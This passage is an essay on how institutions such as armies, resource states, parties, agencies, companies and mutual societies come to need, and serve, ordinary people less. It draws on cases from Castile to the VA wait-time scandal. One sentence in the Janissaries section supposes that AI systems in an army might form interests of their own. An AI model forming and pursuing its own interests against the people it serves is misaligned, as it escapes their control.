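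If mass armies gave ordinary people leverage, it matters what made those armies possible. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) collected figures on thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They concentrated on the 443 cases where they had data for a country in a year it was at war.

| Century | Average army in wartime | Average share of population |
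|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

"Technology and the Era of the Mass Army" attributes the rise and decline of mass armies to changes in transport and weapons. Before railways, an army lived largely on what it could find nearby, so an army of millions would have starved. Trains could carry enough food and ammunition to keep an army that size in the field. In the late twentieth century, guided weapons let states strike from a distance, which made huge armies less useful and easy to target.

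The figures mostly fit. After 1859, when France first made serious use of railways in a war, wartime armies were larger by about 2 million men on average, and by 2.1% of the population. After 1970, roughly when cruise missiles became practical, they shrank by about 1.2 million men, and by 2% of the population. The French Revolution, which many scholars credit with inventing the "nation in arms", had no detectable effect on army size across the thirteen countries. Each extra thousand kilometres of railway was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers, or 32,000 to 35,000 after adjusting for population, income, literacy and democracy.

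The evidence for the decline is weaker than the evidence for the rise. Great powers fought few wars after 1970, and Onorato and colleagues say they can't rule out that states acquired cruise missiles for reasons that also led them to cut their armies. The researchers got similar results when they looked at nuclear weapons instead.

Their statistics explain the size of armies and don't directly test whether soldiers won the vote. They found that democracies at war mobilised about 1.3 percentage points more of their population than other states did. But causation could run either way, since people who can vote may be more willing to serve.

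The main objection is that many states with conscription stayed autocratic. For most of the nineteenth century, European men with money could usually buy their way out of service. Russia ended most such privileges in 1874 but had no elected national parliament until 1906. Japan introduced universal conscription in 1873 and universal male suffrage only in 1925. China has had conscription since 1953 and has held no competitive national election since then. Germany let all men over 25 vote for its imperial parliament in 1871, but that parliament couldn't dismiss the chancellor. Conscripts don't reliably protect democracy either. Argentina had conscription for most of the twentieth century, and its army overthrew elected governments in 1930, 1955 and 1976.

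These cases are consistent with a more limited claim: governments with conscript armies have tended to extend the vote to more men while those armies were fighting, and much less in peacetime. In 1917, when Canada needed conscripts and the public disliked conscription, it gave the vote to everyone serving in its forces, including military nurses. The Soviet Union mobilised on an enormous scale in the Second World War but allowed no free elections. As in the game of loyalty and exit by Clark and colleagues, being needed helps people only if they can credibly threaten to withhold something, and a Soviet soldier who refused to fight could be shot.

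Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973. Neither then took the vote away from anyone, so rights that people may have won through military service have outlasted the need for it. Less formal gains may be easier to lose. Scheve and Stasavage argued in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) that governments raised taxes on the wealthy in the two world wars to compensate for the sacrifices of those who fought. Top tax rates have fallen in most rich democracies since the 1970s, although freer movement of capital and changes in economic thinking could also explain this. These states also still needed the same people as workers and taxpayers. Automated armies could reduce the remaining need for soldiers, but the history since 1970 can't show what happens when a state needs fewer soldiers, workers and taxpayers at the same time.

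### Norway and Alaska

Oil and gas provided 24% of the Norwegian government's revenue in 2000–2003, according to figures that Drelichman and Voth compare with Castile's 29%. Norway found its oil in the late 1960s, when it was already a settled democracy with an effective tax system.

Norway's government pays its petroleum income into a fund that invests only abroad. Each year parliament withdraws enough to cover the gap between the government's spending and its other revenue. Since 2001 a guideline has limited withdrawals, averaged over time, to the fund's expected return after inflation. Politicians first estimated that return at 4% and lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017. If oil brings in an extra 100 kroner, the government can therefore spend about 3 kroner more each year from then on. A minister who wants a new hospital has to find most of the money from taxpayers, even during an oil boom.

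Norway's responsiveness probably didn't come from the fund's rules. Any parliamentary majority could drop the guideline, so it constrains only politicians who are willing to keep it. Swenson and Schmoll (2026), in *Ballots over Barrels*, suggest that such safeguards may result from politicians' willingness to spend carefully instead of causing it. They repeat an older warning that such funds "may work only when they are not needed". The fund has also grown so large that 3% of it now pays for roughly a fifth to a quarter of government spending. Investment returns, rather than oil sales, are slowly making Norway's government less dependent on its taxpayers. So far voters have kept control of the government, and they replaced the governing parties in 2005, 2013 and 2021.

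Alaska gave its residents a reason to defend its oil money. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund, and since 1982 the state has paid residents an annual dividend from the fund's earnings. Jay Hammond, the governor who championed the dividend, wanted every resident to have a personal reason to stop politicians from raiding the fund. In a 1999 advisory vote, about 83% of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government.

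The dividend did not make the state depend on its residents for taxes again. Alaska had abolished its personal income tax in 1980, so residents who receive the cheque can withhold only their votes. The dividend's protection turned out to be political rather than legal. In 2016, after oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend roughly in half, to $1,022, and the state supreme court upheld the cut the next year. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 promising larger payments, then tried to make deep cuts to the state university and faced a recall campaign. Since then, the legislature has kept most dividends below the amount set by the old formula, and the 2025 dividend was $1,000.

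These fights did give residents back a reason to watch public spending, which they lose when a government stops taxing them. Every dollar for schools now competes visibly with the dividend, and people notice a dividend cut because it works like a flat tax on each resident. But residents may watch the size of the cheque more closely than the quality of the schools. Alaska is also a poor guide to an independent oil state, because federal courts and elections constrain its politicians too.

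### Guyana since 2019

Guyana, a South American country of about 800,000 people, is a harder test. ExxonMobil announced a huge offshore oil discovery there in May 2015, and production began in December 2019. The national budget more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2025, and oil now provides over 37% of government revenue. Guyana was a shaky democracy when the oil was found. One of its two main parties draws most of its support from Indo-Guyanese voters, and the other from Afro-Guyanese voters. The party list with the most votes wins the presidency, so even a narrow victory gives the winner control of the executive.

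A political crisis began in Guyana before the oil revenue arrived. In December 2018 the government lost a confidence vote by one vote. The constitution required an election within 90 days, but the government delayed it for over a year. When the opposition narrowly won in March 2020, officials aligned with the government altered the count in the largest district. President David Granger gave up office only after five months of court cases and foreign pressure. This looks like a "presource curse", in which politicians start to misbehave in anticipation of oil revenue.

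Swenson and Schmoll doubt that oil was the main cause. They interviewed eleven people, including politicians, diplomats, officials and journalists, and most thought oil had done no more than add to an existing temptation. Granger's party had rigged elections and refused to accept defeats long before anyone found oil. A former auditor general told them that "oil or no oil, the problem would have been the same". The researchers also looked for signs of the theory's mechanisms. Police spending had grown more slowly than the overall budget, which counts against repression as a mechanism. Public jobs had risen only from 22% of employment in late 2017 to 23% in early 2021, whereas 80–90% of working Kuwaiti and Emirati citizens have public jobs.

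The jobs figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it stops little more than a year after Guyana began producing oil, before most of the increase in spending. Guyana had set up a fund in 2019 with strict limits on withdrawals, but a new government rewrote the law in 2021 and raised the limits sharply in 2024. That year it announced free university tuition, lower electricity bills and a one-off cash grant. Such spending could be patronage or a response to what voters asked for. Swenson and Schmoll point to Timor-Leste, where democracy grew stronger while governments exceeded their fund's spending limits.

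The election of September 2025 suggests that Guyanese voters expect something from the oil. The government won again with a larger majority. A new party came second by promising ordinary people more of the money and drawing on anger at the ExxonMobil contract, under which the companies had taken about 85% of project revenue through 2021. Its leader is a businessman whom the US government had sanctioned for bribery and tax evasion. Swenson and Schmoll conclude that oil has not transformed Guyana's politics, and that its old ethnic and electoral problems remain the main danger. That seems right for the first six years of production, but six years may be too short to tell, since Castile's assembly took more than a century to disappear after the first silver arrived.

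### How the cases were chosen

In both Castile and Kuwait, the people who lost leverage had already lost a political fight before most of the money came. The rebel cities lost to Charles V in the 1520s, and Kuwait's councils closed in 1939. With money from silver and oil, the rulers did not have to reconsider whether to share power. Norway had strong parties, courts and elections before its oil, and it has kept them. This fits Wiens's prediction that a windfall preserves whatever constraints already exist. The people who had leverage had something specific to withhold, and most of them could act together. Cities could refuse a levy and merchants could refuse a loan, but both before and after oil, a Kuwaiti pearl diver had little to bargain with.

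These patterns come from a few cases that are well known because of how they turned out. Castile attracts attention because Spain declined. But France had no silver mine like Potosí, and its national assembly, the Estates General, still did not meet between 1614 and 1789, so kings evidently had other ways to do without assemblies. Norway and Alaska are famous for the opposite reason, since writers looking for a cure for the resource curse keep returning to them. Swenson and Schmoll had a better reason for choosing Guyana. It is a fragile, divided democracy with an enormous windfall, which is where the theory most strongly predicts trouble. Their finding counts against the idea that oil always transforms politics, but a single country can't show how often it does.

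A less selective list would include countries that few people cite as warnings or models. From 2000 to 2003, Norway, Ecuador, Cameroon, Trinidad and Tobago, Indonesia and Vietnam each drew between 24% and 32% of government revenue from oil and gas, close to the share Castile drew from silver at the height of its boom. Norway and Trinidad and Tobago were long-standing democracies, and Indonesia was a new one. Ecuador's army had helped remove an elected president in 2000. Vietnam was a one-party state, and Cameroon had had the same president since 1982.

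## Histories of bureaucracies and member organisations

The kings of Castile and the rulers of Kuwait came to need their subjects less because they got money from elsewhere. The German Social Democratic Party, the largest socialist party in the world before the First World War, had no such money. It lived mainly on what its members paid in subscriptions and for newspapers, and its leaders had to win elections at its congresses. The members paid for the party but, according to the sociologist Robert Michels, did not control it. Michels was active in the party from 1902 to 1907, as Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) recounts. He concluded that a few people at the top ran it, and that any large organisation would go the same way.

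### How officials came to run a workers' party

Michels starts his argument in *Oligarchy*, an abridgement of his 1911 book *Political Parties*, with the size of organisations. Ten thousand members can't meet often enough to run an organisation, and in 1911 they couldn't all have heard the speaker, so they choose delegates. Young organisations controlled their delegates closely. In the early leagues of Italian farm workers, a representative needed written authority signed by every member before he could negotiate over wages. Any member could inspect the accounts, partly so that everyone would learn enough bookkeeping to take over. Some early English trade unions picked delegates by rotation or by lot.

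These arrangements broke down as the work became harder. A delegate who had to understand labour law and argue over tariffs needed training and time, so the organisation began to pay him. In the early days of German socialism, the party's local agent kept his ordinary job and lived like his workmates. By 1911 full-time politicians had mostly replaced such agents, and the party ran a school in Berlin to train more. Of its 141 students in 1910–11, 52 already worked for the movement and 49 got jobs in it as soon as the course ended. The other 40 had to go back to manual labour, which gave officials who saw it good reason to keep their own posts.

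Paid officials also knew the budget and the rules of procedure better than the members they worked for, who received only summary reports. The officials ran the party's newspapers and pressed colleagues who disagreed with them to give up independent journals. In some districts, leaders took turns nominating one another as delegates to the party congress, and members seldom noticed. When young socialists started their own movement, the leaders set up a committee to guide it and gave the young people four of the twelve seats.

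Members could still vote a leader out, but then they had to find someone with the skills to replace him. Michels considered this difficulty the main cause of oligarchy. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialists in the Italian parliament resigned after refusing to support a general strike that the rank and file wanted. Voters re-elected all but three of them. Although the members could withhold their subscriptions, they gave way to leaders who could withhold their skills.

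In the last step of Michels's argument, the organisation becomes cautious once its leaders are secure. A party with a treasury, printing presses and hundreds of employees has a lot to lose if the police shut it down, so Michels expected even the most revolutionary party to turn conservative. In 1906 the German party in effect gave trade union leaders a veto over any mass strike, which those leaders feared would empty their strike funds. In August 1914 its deputies voted to pay for the war. Many ordinary members also feared a Russian invasion, so the deputies may have been doing what their voters wanted. The vote is therefore weaker evidence for Michels's argument than the proof many readers have taken it to be.

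The same doubt applies to much of the book, because Michels showed that leaders were hard to remove but didn't measure how far their decisions departed from what members wanted. He thought most members were glad to have someone else do the work. He also allowed that a leader has to keep in touch with members' opinions because a rival might use those opinions against him, and that better-educated members could exercise more control. His slogan, "Who says organization, says oligarchy", leaves all this out. Jacobin's critique accepts that large parties at least tend to fall under the control of their professional staff, which is easier to defend than the claim that they always do.

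### A union with two parties

The International Typographical Union, a union of North American printers, was an exception to the law Michels proposed. It had two lasting political parties, which fought real elections and regularly replaced each other in office. Members often voted down pay rises for their own officers. Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied the union in *Union Democracy* (1956). AcaWiki's summary, *Union democracy*, describes the book as an extended rebuttal of Michels.

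The three sociologists attributed the union's democracy to a combination of conditions, several of which meant that a step in Michels's argument didn't hold. Printers earned good wages and officers earned only somewhat more, so a defeated president could return to the composing room without losing much. Strong local unions had existed before the international one, and they gave opponents a base that the head office didn't control. Union rules assigned work by seniority, so a printer could campaign against the leadership without risking his job. Because many printers worked nights, they spent their free time with other printers in clubs and sports leagues, where they learned political skills and heard news from people other than the union's officers.

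Lipset later wrote in *This Week's Citation Classic* that the study could show how people with similar personal traits behaved differently in different surroundings. This suggests that the printers' surroundings mattered, even if printers were also unusually keen on politics. But nearly all the favourable conditions occurred together in one union, so nobody can tell which were necessary. Lipset and his colleagues were almost as pessimistic as Michels, because so few other organisations met the conditions.

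The conditions also depended on typesetting being a skilled, well-paid trade, which kept the union's officers and members on a similar footing. From the 1960s computers took over typesetting, the union shrank, and in 1987 what remained of it merged into the much larger Communications Workers of America. The trade had largely disappeared by then, though the union's constitution hadn't failed.

### Rules that become ends

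Michels's officials put the organisation ahead of its purpose because they depended on it for their living. In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), the sociologist Robert K. Merton described how officials could do the same out of conscientiousness. An office that handles thousands of cases needs its staff to behave predictably, so it trains them to follow rules and rewards them with promotion and a pension. Over time they come to value the rule for its own sake, and apply it in cases its writers never foresaw, where it defeats its purpose. This is one form of goal displacement, in which an organisation's rules, targets or survival replace its purpose.

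Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who had flown Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen applied for US citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence. The naturalisation bureau turned him down because he had left the country on a ship flying the American flag to join Byrd's American expedition. Officials said they had no authority to treat the expedition's Antarctic base as American soil.

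Merton added that officials who enter together and rise by seniority have little reason to compete, and tend to defend one another against the public and elected politicians. This makes it harder for outsiders to correct them. But his essay argues from illustrations and doesn't show how often rules defeat their purpose. Rigid rules also protect people, since an official who bends the residence rule for a famous pilot may also bend it for a cousin. A claimant can at least argue with a rigid official, which she can't do with software that removes officials' discretion.

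### The Tennessee Valley Authority

An organisation can also give up part of its purpose to win allies. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933 to build dams, control floods and sell cheap electricity in one of the poorest regions of the United States. Private power companies wanted to stop it, and many local people distrusted Washington. The agency's leaders promised to work through the valley's existing institutions, and called this "grass-roots" democracy. They handed most of the farm programme to the state agricultural colleges and their county agents.

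The sociologist Philip Selznick studied the Tennessee Valley Authority's farm programme in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). County agents worked closely with the American Farm Bureau Federation, which mainly represented better-off farmers, and those farmers benefited most from the agency's fertiliser programme. Tenants had much less say, and the programme largely bypassed the colleges that served Black farmers. The agency's agricultural staff then took their partners' side on other matters. They worked to keep rival federal farm agencies out of the valley and helped reverse a policy, unpopular with landowners, of buying wide strips of land around the new reservoirs for public use.

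Selznick called this co-optation, meaning that an organisation brings outsiders into its decisions to head off a threat to its stability or survival. In return, the agency got local defenders for its electricity programme, which brought power to many poor households. Its leaders may have thought the exchange worthwhile. It's also possible that they gave up nothing they wanted, because the director responsible for agriculture, Harcourt Morgan, had been president of the University of Tennessee and may have preferred the colleges' approach from the start.

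The case is close to the border between drift and capture. The Farm Bureau knew what it wanted and worked for it, as Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires, but the agency had given it the opportunity for reasons of its own. The agency had also come to depend on people in the valley for support. It became more responsive to organised farmers because they could give or withhold that support much more easily than tenants could.

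### The March of Dimes after polio

Putting survival first doesn't always harm the people an organisation serves. President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio, and its volunteers raised money through the March of Dimes campaign. The foundation paid for patients' care and for research, including Jonas Salk's work on a vaccine, which passed its trial in April 1955. Cases in the United States fell from nearly 58,000 in 1952 to under 6,000 in 1957. By then the foundation had nearly achieved its purpose, but it still had a national network of volunteers who knew how to raise money.

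The sociologist David Sills, who was studying those volunteers at the time, reported in *The Volunteers* (1957) that many had become attached to the foundation itself and its way of working. He expected it to find a new cause. In 1958 the foundation announced that it would turn to birth defects and arthritis. It later concentrated on the health of babies and campaigned for women to take folic acid, a vitamin that prevents some serious defects of the spine and brain.

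The outcome was arguably better than closing down, since a new charity would have needed years to build such a network. Donors also had a say, because they could have stopped giving. Polio survivors had more reason to worry, because many still needed braces, surgery or help with breathing and now had to compete with other causes for the foundation's attention.

Some organisations have survived without finding useful new work. The Townsend movement, which campaigned in the 1930s for generous old-age pensions, lost much of its purpose as Social Security grew. The sociologist Sheldon Messinger found in 1955 that its remaining leaders were putting their effort into social events and selling vitamins. Both organisations had staff and supporters who wanted to carry on, so the wish to survive can't explain why only one found useful work.

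### Waiting lists at the veterans' hospitals

The best-documented case of a target replacing a purpose comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for veterans. In 2011 its senior officials set a target wait of 14 days for new appointments and based bonuses on meeting it, a decision that VA auditors later called "an organizational leadership failure", according to Medical Xpress (2014).

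Clerks could meet the target on paper because of how VA measured waits. For a new patient, VA counted from the day a clerk created the appointment or put the patient on the official electronic waiting list, so a request left in a drawer had no recorded wait. For an established patient, VA counted from the "desired date", the day the patient or doctor wanted the visit. If such a patient asked on 1 March to be seen at once and the first free slot was on 10 June, a clerk who entered 10 June as the desired date would record a wait of zero days instead of 101.

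In 2014, after whistleblowers alleged that veterans in Phoenix had died waiting for care, VA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, randomly sampled 226 primary care appointments for new patients there. Its *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014) compared the recorded waits with those the office could reconstruct.

| New primary care patients in Phoenix, fiscal year 2013 | VA's records | Inspector general's finding |
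|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 24 days | 115 days |
| Share waiting more than 14 days | 43% | 84% |

At least a quarter of these patients had received some other care while they waited, such as emergency care. But the inspectors also found 1,700 veterans waiting for an appointment who weren't on the official list. By August the number had passed 3,500, according to VA OIG's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014). Forty patients had died while on the official list. Among all the patients they reviewed, the inspectors found 28 cases in which delay had mattered clinically, but they couldn't establish that delay had caused any deaths.

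Sharon Helman, the director of the Phoenix VA hospital, made faster access her "Wildly Important Goal" and put up posters showing each clinic's progress. One measure, the wait for a doctor's third-next free appointment, fell from 111 days to 18 between February and May 2013. During those months clerks were holding back new patients' requests instead of booking them, which made the doctors' calendars look emptier. Helman reported that half of new patients were getting an appointment within 14 days. The VA's inspector general put the true figure at about 16% for the month she had relied on. She received a performance award of $8,495, which the VA later took back. One of her analysts had objected in July 2013 that veterans were waiting at least six weeks for a call to book an appointment. An ethics meeting recommended telling all staff how many veterans were waiting, but the hospital didn't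 do so.

VA OIG's *Administrative Summary of Investigation* (2017) reports no evidence of a management scheme and no secret lists, despite press reports of them. The inspector general and the FBI spent years investigating. They went through more than a million emails and files, and criminal investigators interviewed 190 current and former employees. Low-level clerks had altered dates, mostly because they had little training, had misunderstood a confusing measure, or were following habits long common across VA. Of the 1,700 veterans first found missing from the official list, about 1,100 were on a computer report of new enrollees that the hospital didn't use for booking, about 400 were on printouts that nobody had typed in, and about 200 were pending referrals from other departments. One supervisor was supposed to enter the names from the printouts while also training new clerks, and she had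 warned her superiors that she couldn't cope. The hospital lost about 23 clerks in the autumn of 2013, and for roughly a month nobody worked on the list, even though doctors had free appointments.

These findings fit drift much better than fraud, but they don't rule out that the target did harm or that managers were at fault. In 2014 the inspectors found that senior staff knew about the unofficial lists and the improper booking. Of 79 employees they interviewed, 11 said they had "fixed" long waits or had been told to. The 2017 investigation concluded that waiting times counted for only about a tenth of the director's rating, and that the altered dates had nothing to do with the delays. Yet one clerk told the investigators that, because of the director's goal, she couldn't book a veteran from the list unless she found a slot within two weeks. If she was right, the target kept people waiting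 without an appointment date. Performance pay may also have mattered more to doctors, since theirs depended partly on how soon their third-next free appointment was.

Similar problems existed outside Phoenix. VA (2014) reported on more than 3,700 interviews with staff across the country, in which 13% of scheduling staff said they had been told to enter a date other than the one the veteran had asked for. The department called the 14-day target unattainable and dropped it. Formal oversight had identified the scheduling problems years earlier but had not stopped them. The inspector general had published 18 reports on them since 2005, and in 2010 a senior official had sent hospitals a memo describing many of the same tricks.

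VA's wait-time records were still inaccurate after it dropped the target. Using a random sample from North Carolina and Virginia, VA OIG's *Audit of Veteran Wait Time Data, Choice Access, and Consult Management* (2017) estimated that new patients waited more than 30 days for 36% of their appointments, compared with 10% in VA's system. A 2018 VA OIG audit with the same title, covering a region centred on Kansas and Missouri, estimated 18%, while VA's system again showed 10%. The audits covered different regions, so the smaller gap doesn't prove that VA was improving.

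By then the errors also affected access to private care, because since 2014 veterans who faced a wait of over 30 days had been entitled to see a private doctor at VA's expense. In the North Carolina and Virginia region, staff failed to identify about 13,800 appointments in one quarter that should have given a veteran this choice. In Clark and colleagues' terms, Congress had given veterans an exit, but inaccurate dates kept many of them from using it. The exit also didn't work very well, since 82% of those who did get outside care still waited more than 30 days.

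In 2019 an official from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, testified that VA's waiting-time data were still unreliable, as *5 Years After Nationwide Scandal, VA Still Struggles to Track Wait Times* (2019) reported. More recent findings mainly concern delays and missing data, not false dates. VA OIG's *Audit of Consult Timeliness for VA and Community Care* found that about half of referrals in late 2024 missed the standard for how soon a veteran should receive care from VA or outside doctors, and that the problems had persisted into January 2026. VA OIG (2026) found that 13 of 15 facilities lacked the key data for checking whether they answered calls about specialist care promptly. Most mental health visits now happen on time, although referrals lag, according to Military Times' *Majority of VA mental health visits are timely but referrals lag*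 (2026).

### The Janissaries

The Janissaries, the standing infantry of the Ottoman sultans, could depose their superiors, whereas VA's clerks could frustrate theirs only by entering the wrong dates. The sultans created the corps in the fourteenth century to have soldiers loyal only to them. For a long time they filled it by taking Christian boys from villages in the Balkans, converting them to Islam and training them as the sultan's slaves. A Janissary couldn't marry while in service or practise a trade, and he had no powerful relatives.

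The rules loosened over the sixteenth century. Janissaries married, got their sons into the corps and took up trades to supplement their pay. Their numbers grew from about 13,000 in the 1560s to nearly 38,000 by 1609. By the early nineteenth century the payroll listed more than 100,000 names. Many belonged to men who never fought, because people bought and sold the certificates that entitled the holder to a soldier's pay. A force that had once depended entirely on the sultan had become a hereditary interest group with its own income. The sultan still had no other army in the capital strong enough to oppose it.

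The Janissaries used this position to protect themselves. They deposed and killed Osman II in 1622, when rumours spread that he meant to replace them. Selim III trained a new army on European lines in the 1790s, after defeats by Russia showed how far the old one had fallen behind. In 1807 a revolt backed by the Janissaries overthrew him and broke up the new force. His cousin Mahmud II spent years placing loyal officers in the corps and winning over the artillery and the religious scholars. When the Janissaries mutinied in June 1826 against another reform plan, he shelled their barracks, killed thousands and abolished the corps.

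Some historians now take a kinder view of all this than the nineteenth-century reformers, who described it as corruption they had defeated. In *The Second Ottoman Empire* (2010), Baki Tezcan argues that the Janissaries and their allies put real limits on royal power, much as parliaments did elsewhere. By the eighteenth century a large share of the Janissaries were craftsmen and shopkeepers, so a sultan who angered the tradesmen of Istanbul risked angering his own infantry.

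Both accounts can be true. The sultan's dependence on armed men restrained him, but those men decided which of his actions to block, and they stopped him from modernising the army as firmly as they stopped him from ruling as he liked. The arrangement gave craftsmen some protection, but peasants, who paid much of the tax that supported the corps, had far less influence over it. A ruler with an army of AI systems would escape the kind of restraint that the corps imposed, unless the systems formed interests of their own.

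After 1826 Mahmud could build the army he wanted and bring provincial strongmen under control. The historian Donald Quataert argued that because urban workers had lost their armed protectors, the government could more easily open its markets to foreign goods. It did so in an 1838 treaty with Britain, which banned state monopolies and lowered many of the barriers for foreign merchants.

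## Histories of corporations and mutual societies

A state has citizens and a union has members, but people disagree about whom a corporation exists to serve. In 1931 Adolf Berle, an American law professor, argued that managers held their powers in trust for shareholders. Merrick Dodd, another law professor, replied that companies also had duties to workers, customers and the public. Berle answered that until someone worked out how to enforce those other duties, relaxing the duty to shareholders would leave managers answering to nobody. Whether a company has drifted can depend on who is right. For example, a bank that raises its mortgage rates to pay a bigger dividend has become more responsive to its shareholders and less so to its borrowers.

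### The East India Company in Bengal

The English East India Company, founded in 1600, belonged to shareholders in London. For a century and a half it mostly shipped silver to India, bought textiles there and sold them in Europe. Weavers and merchants in Bengal could turn down a poor offer and sell to the Dutch or the French.

The Company's army defeated Bengal's ruler in 1757 and a wider alliance in 1764. In August 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect revenue, mostly from land, in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. The Company used this money to finance its trade and its armies, according to Cast in Stone's *1765, The Grant of Diwani*. It no longer had to send much silver to Bengal, because it could buy cloth there with the taxes it collected. The trading company had become a government, but the people it taxed had no vote at its meetings in London. It didn't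 need to bargain with them, because it had the strongest army in the region.

The shareholders soon wanted their part of the windfall, and in 1766 they raised the dividend from 6% to 10% against the directors' advice. By 1771 it had reached 12.5%. From 1767 the British government also took £400,000 a year.

Drought ruined the harvests of 1769, and famine followed. Estimates of the dead range from one million to ten million, the higher figure being about a third of the population. The Company spent little on relief. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, reported that the Company had collected more revenue in 1771 than in 1768, before the famine. He attributed this to the revenue "being violently kept up to its former standard". One method was to make surviving villagers pay the taxes of neighbours who had died or fled.

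Olson's "stationary bandit", a ruler who stays to tax the same people year after year, would have done more to keep them alive than the East India Company did in Bengal. Adam Smith suggested why in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). The Company's officials wanted to make a fortune and go home, after which nothing that happened to Bengal could hurt them. Many shareholders cared less about the dividend than about getting their friends posts in India. Although the Company stayed in Bengal for generations, the people who made its decisions had little stake in the province's future.

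Company officials also made private fortunes. Robert Clive, who commanded the army in 1757, accepted £234,000 from the ruler he had just installed. Banglapedia blames the famine on officials "plundering the country in the name of private trade" after Clive left India in 1767. But this plunder often cost the Company money, so shareholders had a reason to stop it. The land revenue, however, went into the Company's own accounts, and honest officials would have collected it too.

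The new revenue did not keep the Company solvent. It spent heavily on wars and dividends, had warehouses full of unsold tea, and ran out of cash in the credit crisis of 1772. Parliament lent it £1.4 million in 1773, capped the dividend at 6% until the Company repaid the loan, and set up a governor-general, a council and a supreme court in Calcutta. Parliament could impose these controls because the Company now needed its money. Bengal's taxpayers supplied far more money, but they couldn't withhold it and had no such control.

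The Company's charter had never required it to serve Bengalis, so it is more accurate to say that Bengal's government drifted away from them when the Company took it over. Even that is hard to prove, because earlier rulers also taxed heavily and nobody knows how they would have handled the same drought.

### Owners and managers

The Company's shareholders could at least meet and overrule their directors. By the twentieth century, many companies had too many shareholders for this to be practical. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Berle and the economist Gardiner Means studied the 200 largest American companies outside finance. They concluded that managers controlled 44% of these companies, which held 58% of the group's wealth, because no shareholder owned enough to take charge. The telephone company AT&T had more than half a million shareholders, and the largest owned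 less than 1%. Small shareholders had as little reason to campaign against a bad manager as one person in Olson's example had to rise up against a tyrant. Most signed over their votes to the people management suggested.

Michael Jensen and William Meckling gave the standard reply in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). Suppose a woman who runs a company spends $100,000 of its money on a grander office. The office costs her $100,000 if she owns the whole company, but only $5,000 if she has sold 95% of the shares. Investors can foresee this and will pay less for the shares, so before she sells them she has a reason to accept audits and limits on her spending. Some waste remains, but investors accept it because large companies have other advantages. Other economists added that bad management lowers the share price, which lets an outsider buy the company cheaply and replace the managers.

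Later studies found that this discipline is real but incomplete. In *What Do Firms Do with Cash Windfalls?* (1994), Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer looked at eleven American companies that had received large sums from lawsuits. The money didn't give the companies any better investments to make, so they could have paid it out to shareholders. Managers mostly kept it in the company or spent it on acquisitions, apparently to keep the company independent and themselves in charge. The sample is small, but these managers acted much as rentier state theorists expect rulers to act.

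*Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) used a larger natural experiment, the laws that many US states passed in the 1980s to make hostile takeovers harder. Managers protected by these laws paid their workers more, closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, and productivity and profits fell. The threat of takeover had evidently been restraining them. Managers became less responsive to shareholders, though workers may have seen the change as a gain. In an earlier study, the same economists found that oil executives' pay rose with the world oil price, which they did not control. Companies with a large shareholder on the board were less likely to reward executives for luck.

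Ownership is also less scattered than it was in 1932. A few managers of index funds now hold around a fifth of the shares in large American companies, though they have little incentive to supervise each company closely. Some founders keep control by holding shares with extra votes. When Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, went public in November 2026, its founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Other shareholders in such a company can sell their shares but can't outvote the founders.

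### Building societies that became banks

A British building society avoids the conflict between owners and customers by making them the same people. Savers deposit money, the society lends it to home buyers, and both groups are members. Each saver has one vote, however large the account. A society can therefore be judged by how well it serves its members' interests, but present and future members may want different things.

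The Building Societies Act 1986 let a society become a shareholder-owned bank if three-quarters of the savers' votes and a majority of the borrowers' votes were in favour. This gave members a way to cash in reserves that earlier generations had built up. Abbey National converted in 1989, and the PRA Rulebook, published by Britain's banking regulator, lists ten approved transfers between then and 2000.

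Prosser recalls in *Comeuppance for carpetbaggers* that managers argued conversion would let a society raise money more flexibly, expand and diversify. Members had a simpler reason to agree, since conversion brought them a payout. The Independent reported that nearly 900,000 investors in Northern Rock received 500 shares each, worth £2,315. People known as carpetbaggers opened accounts at one society after another in the hope of a payment. At Bradford & Bingley, members pushed for conversion against the board's wishes. Stephen Major, a plumber from Northern Ireland, started the process, and members voted to end 149 years of mutual ownership for about £730 each, according to The Independent's *There's still room for the mutuals*.

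The members at the time voted to convert, so conversion was not a drift away from their wishes. Future savers and borrowers had the most to lose, but they had no vote. If a bank with £10 billion of mortgages pays £50 million a year in dividends, that equals half a percentage point of mortgage interest, which a mutual could have given to its customers. Gosling, a journalist, describes a parliamentary inquiry that found that savers got lower rates and borrowers paid higher ones after conversion. Customers could still move to one of the remaining societies, which regularly topped the best-rate tables.

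Four of the ten societies went straight to existing banks. The other six floated on the stock market:

| Society | Floated | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Abbey National | 1989 | Santander bought it in 2004 |
| Alliance & Leicester | 1997 | Santander bought it during the crisis of 2008 |
| Halifax | 1997 | Merged with Bank of Scotland in 2001; Lloyds took over the group in January 2009 |
| Woolwich | 1997 | Barclays bought it in 2000 |
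| Northern Rock | 1997 | The government nationalised it in February 2008 |
| Bradford & Bingley | 2000 | The government took over its mortgages in September 2008, and Santander bought its savings business |

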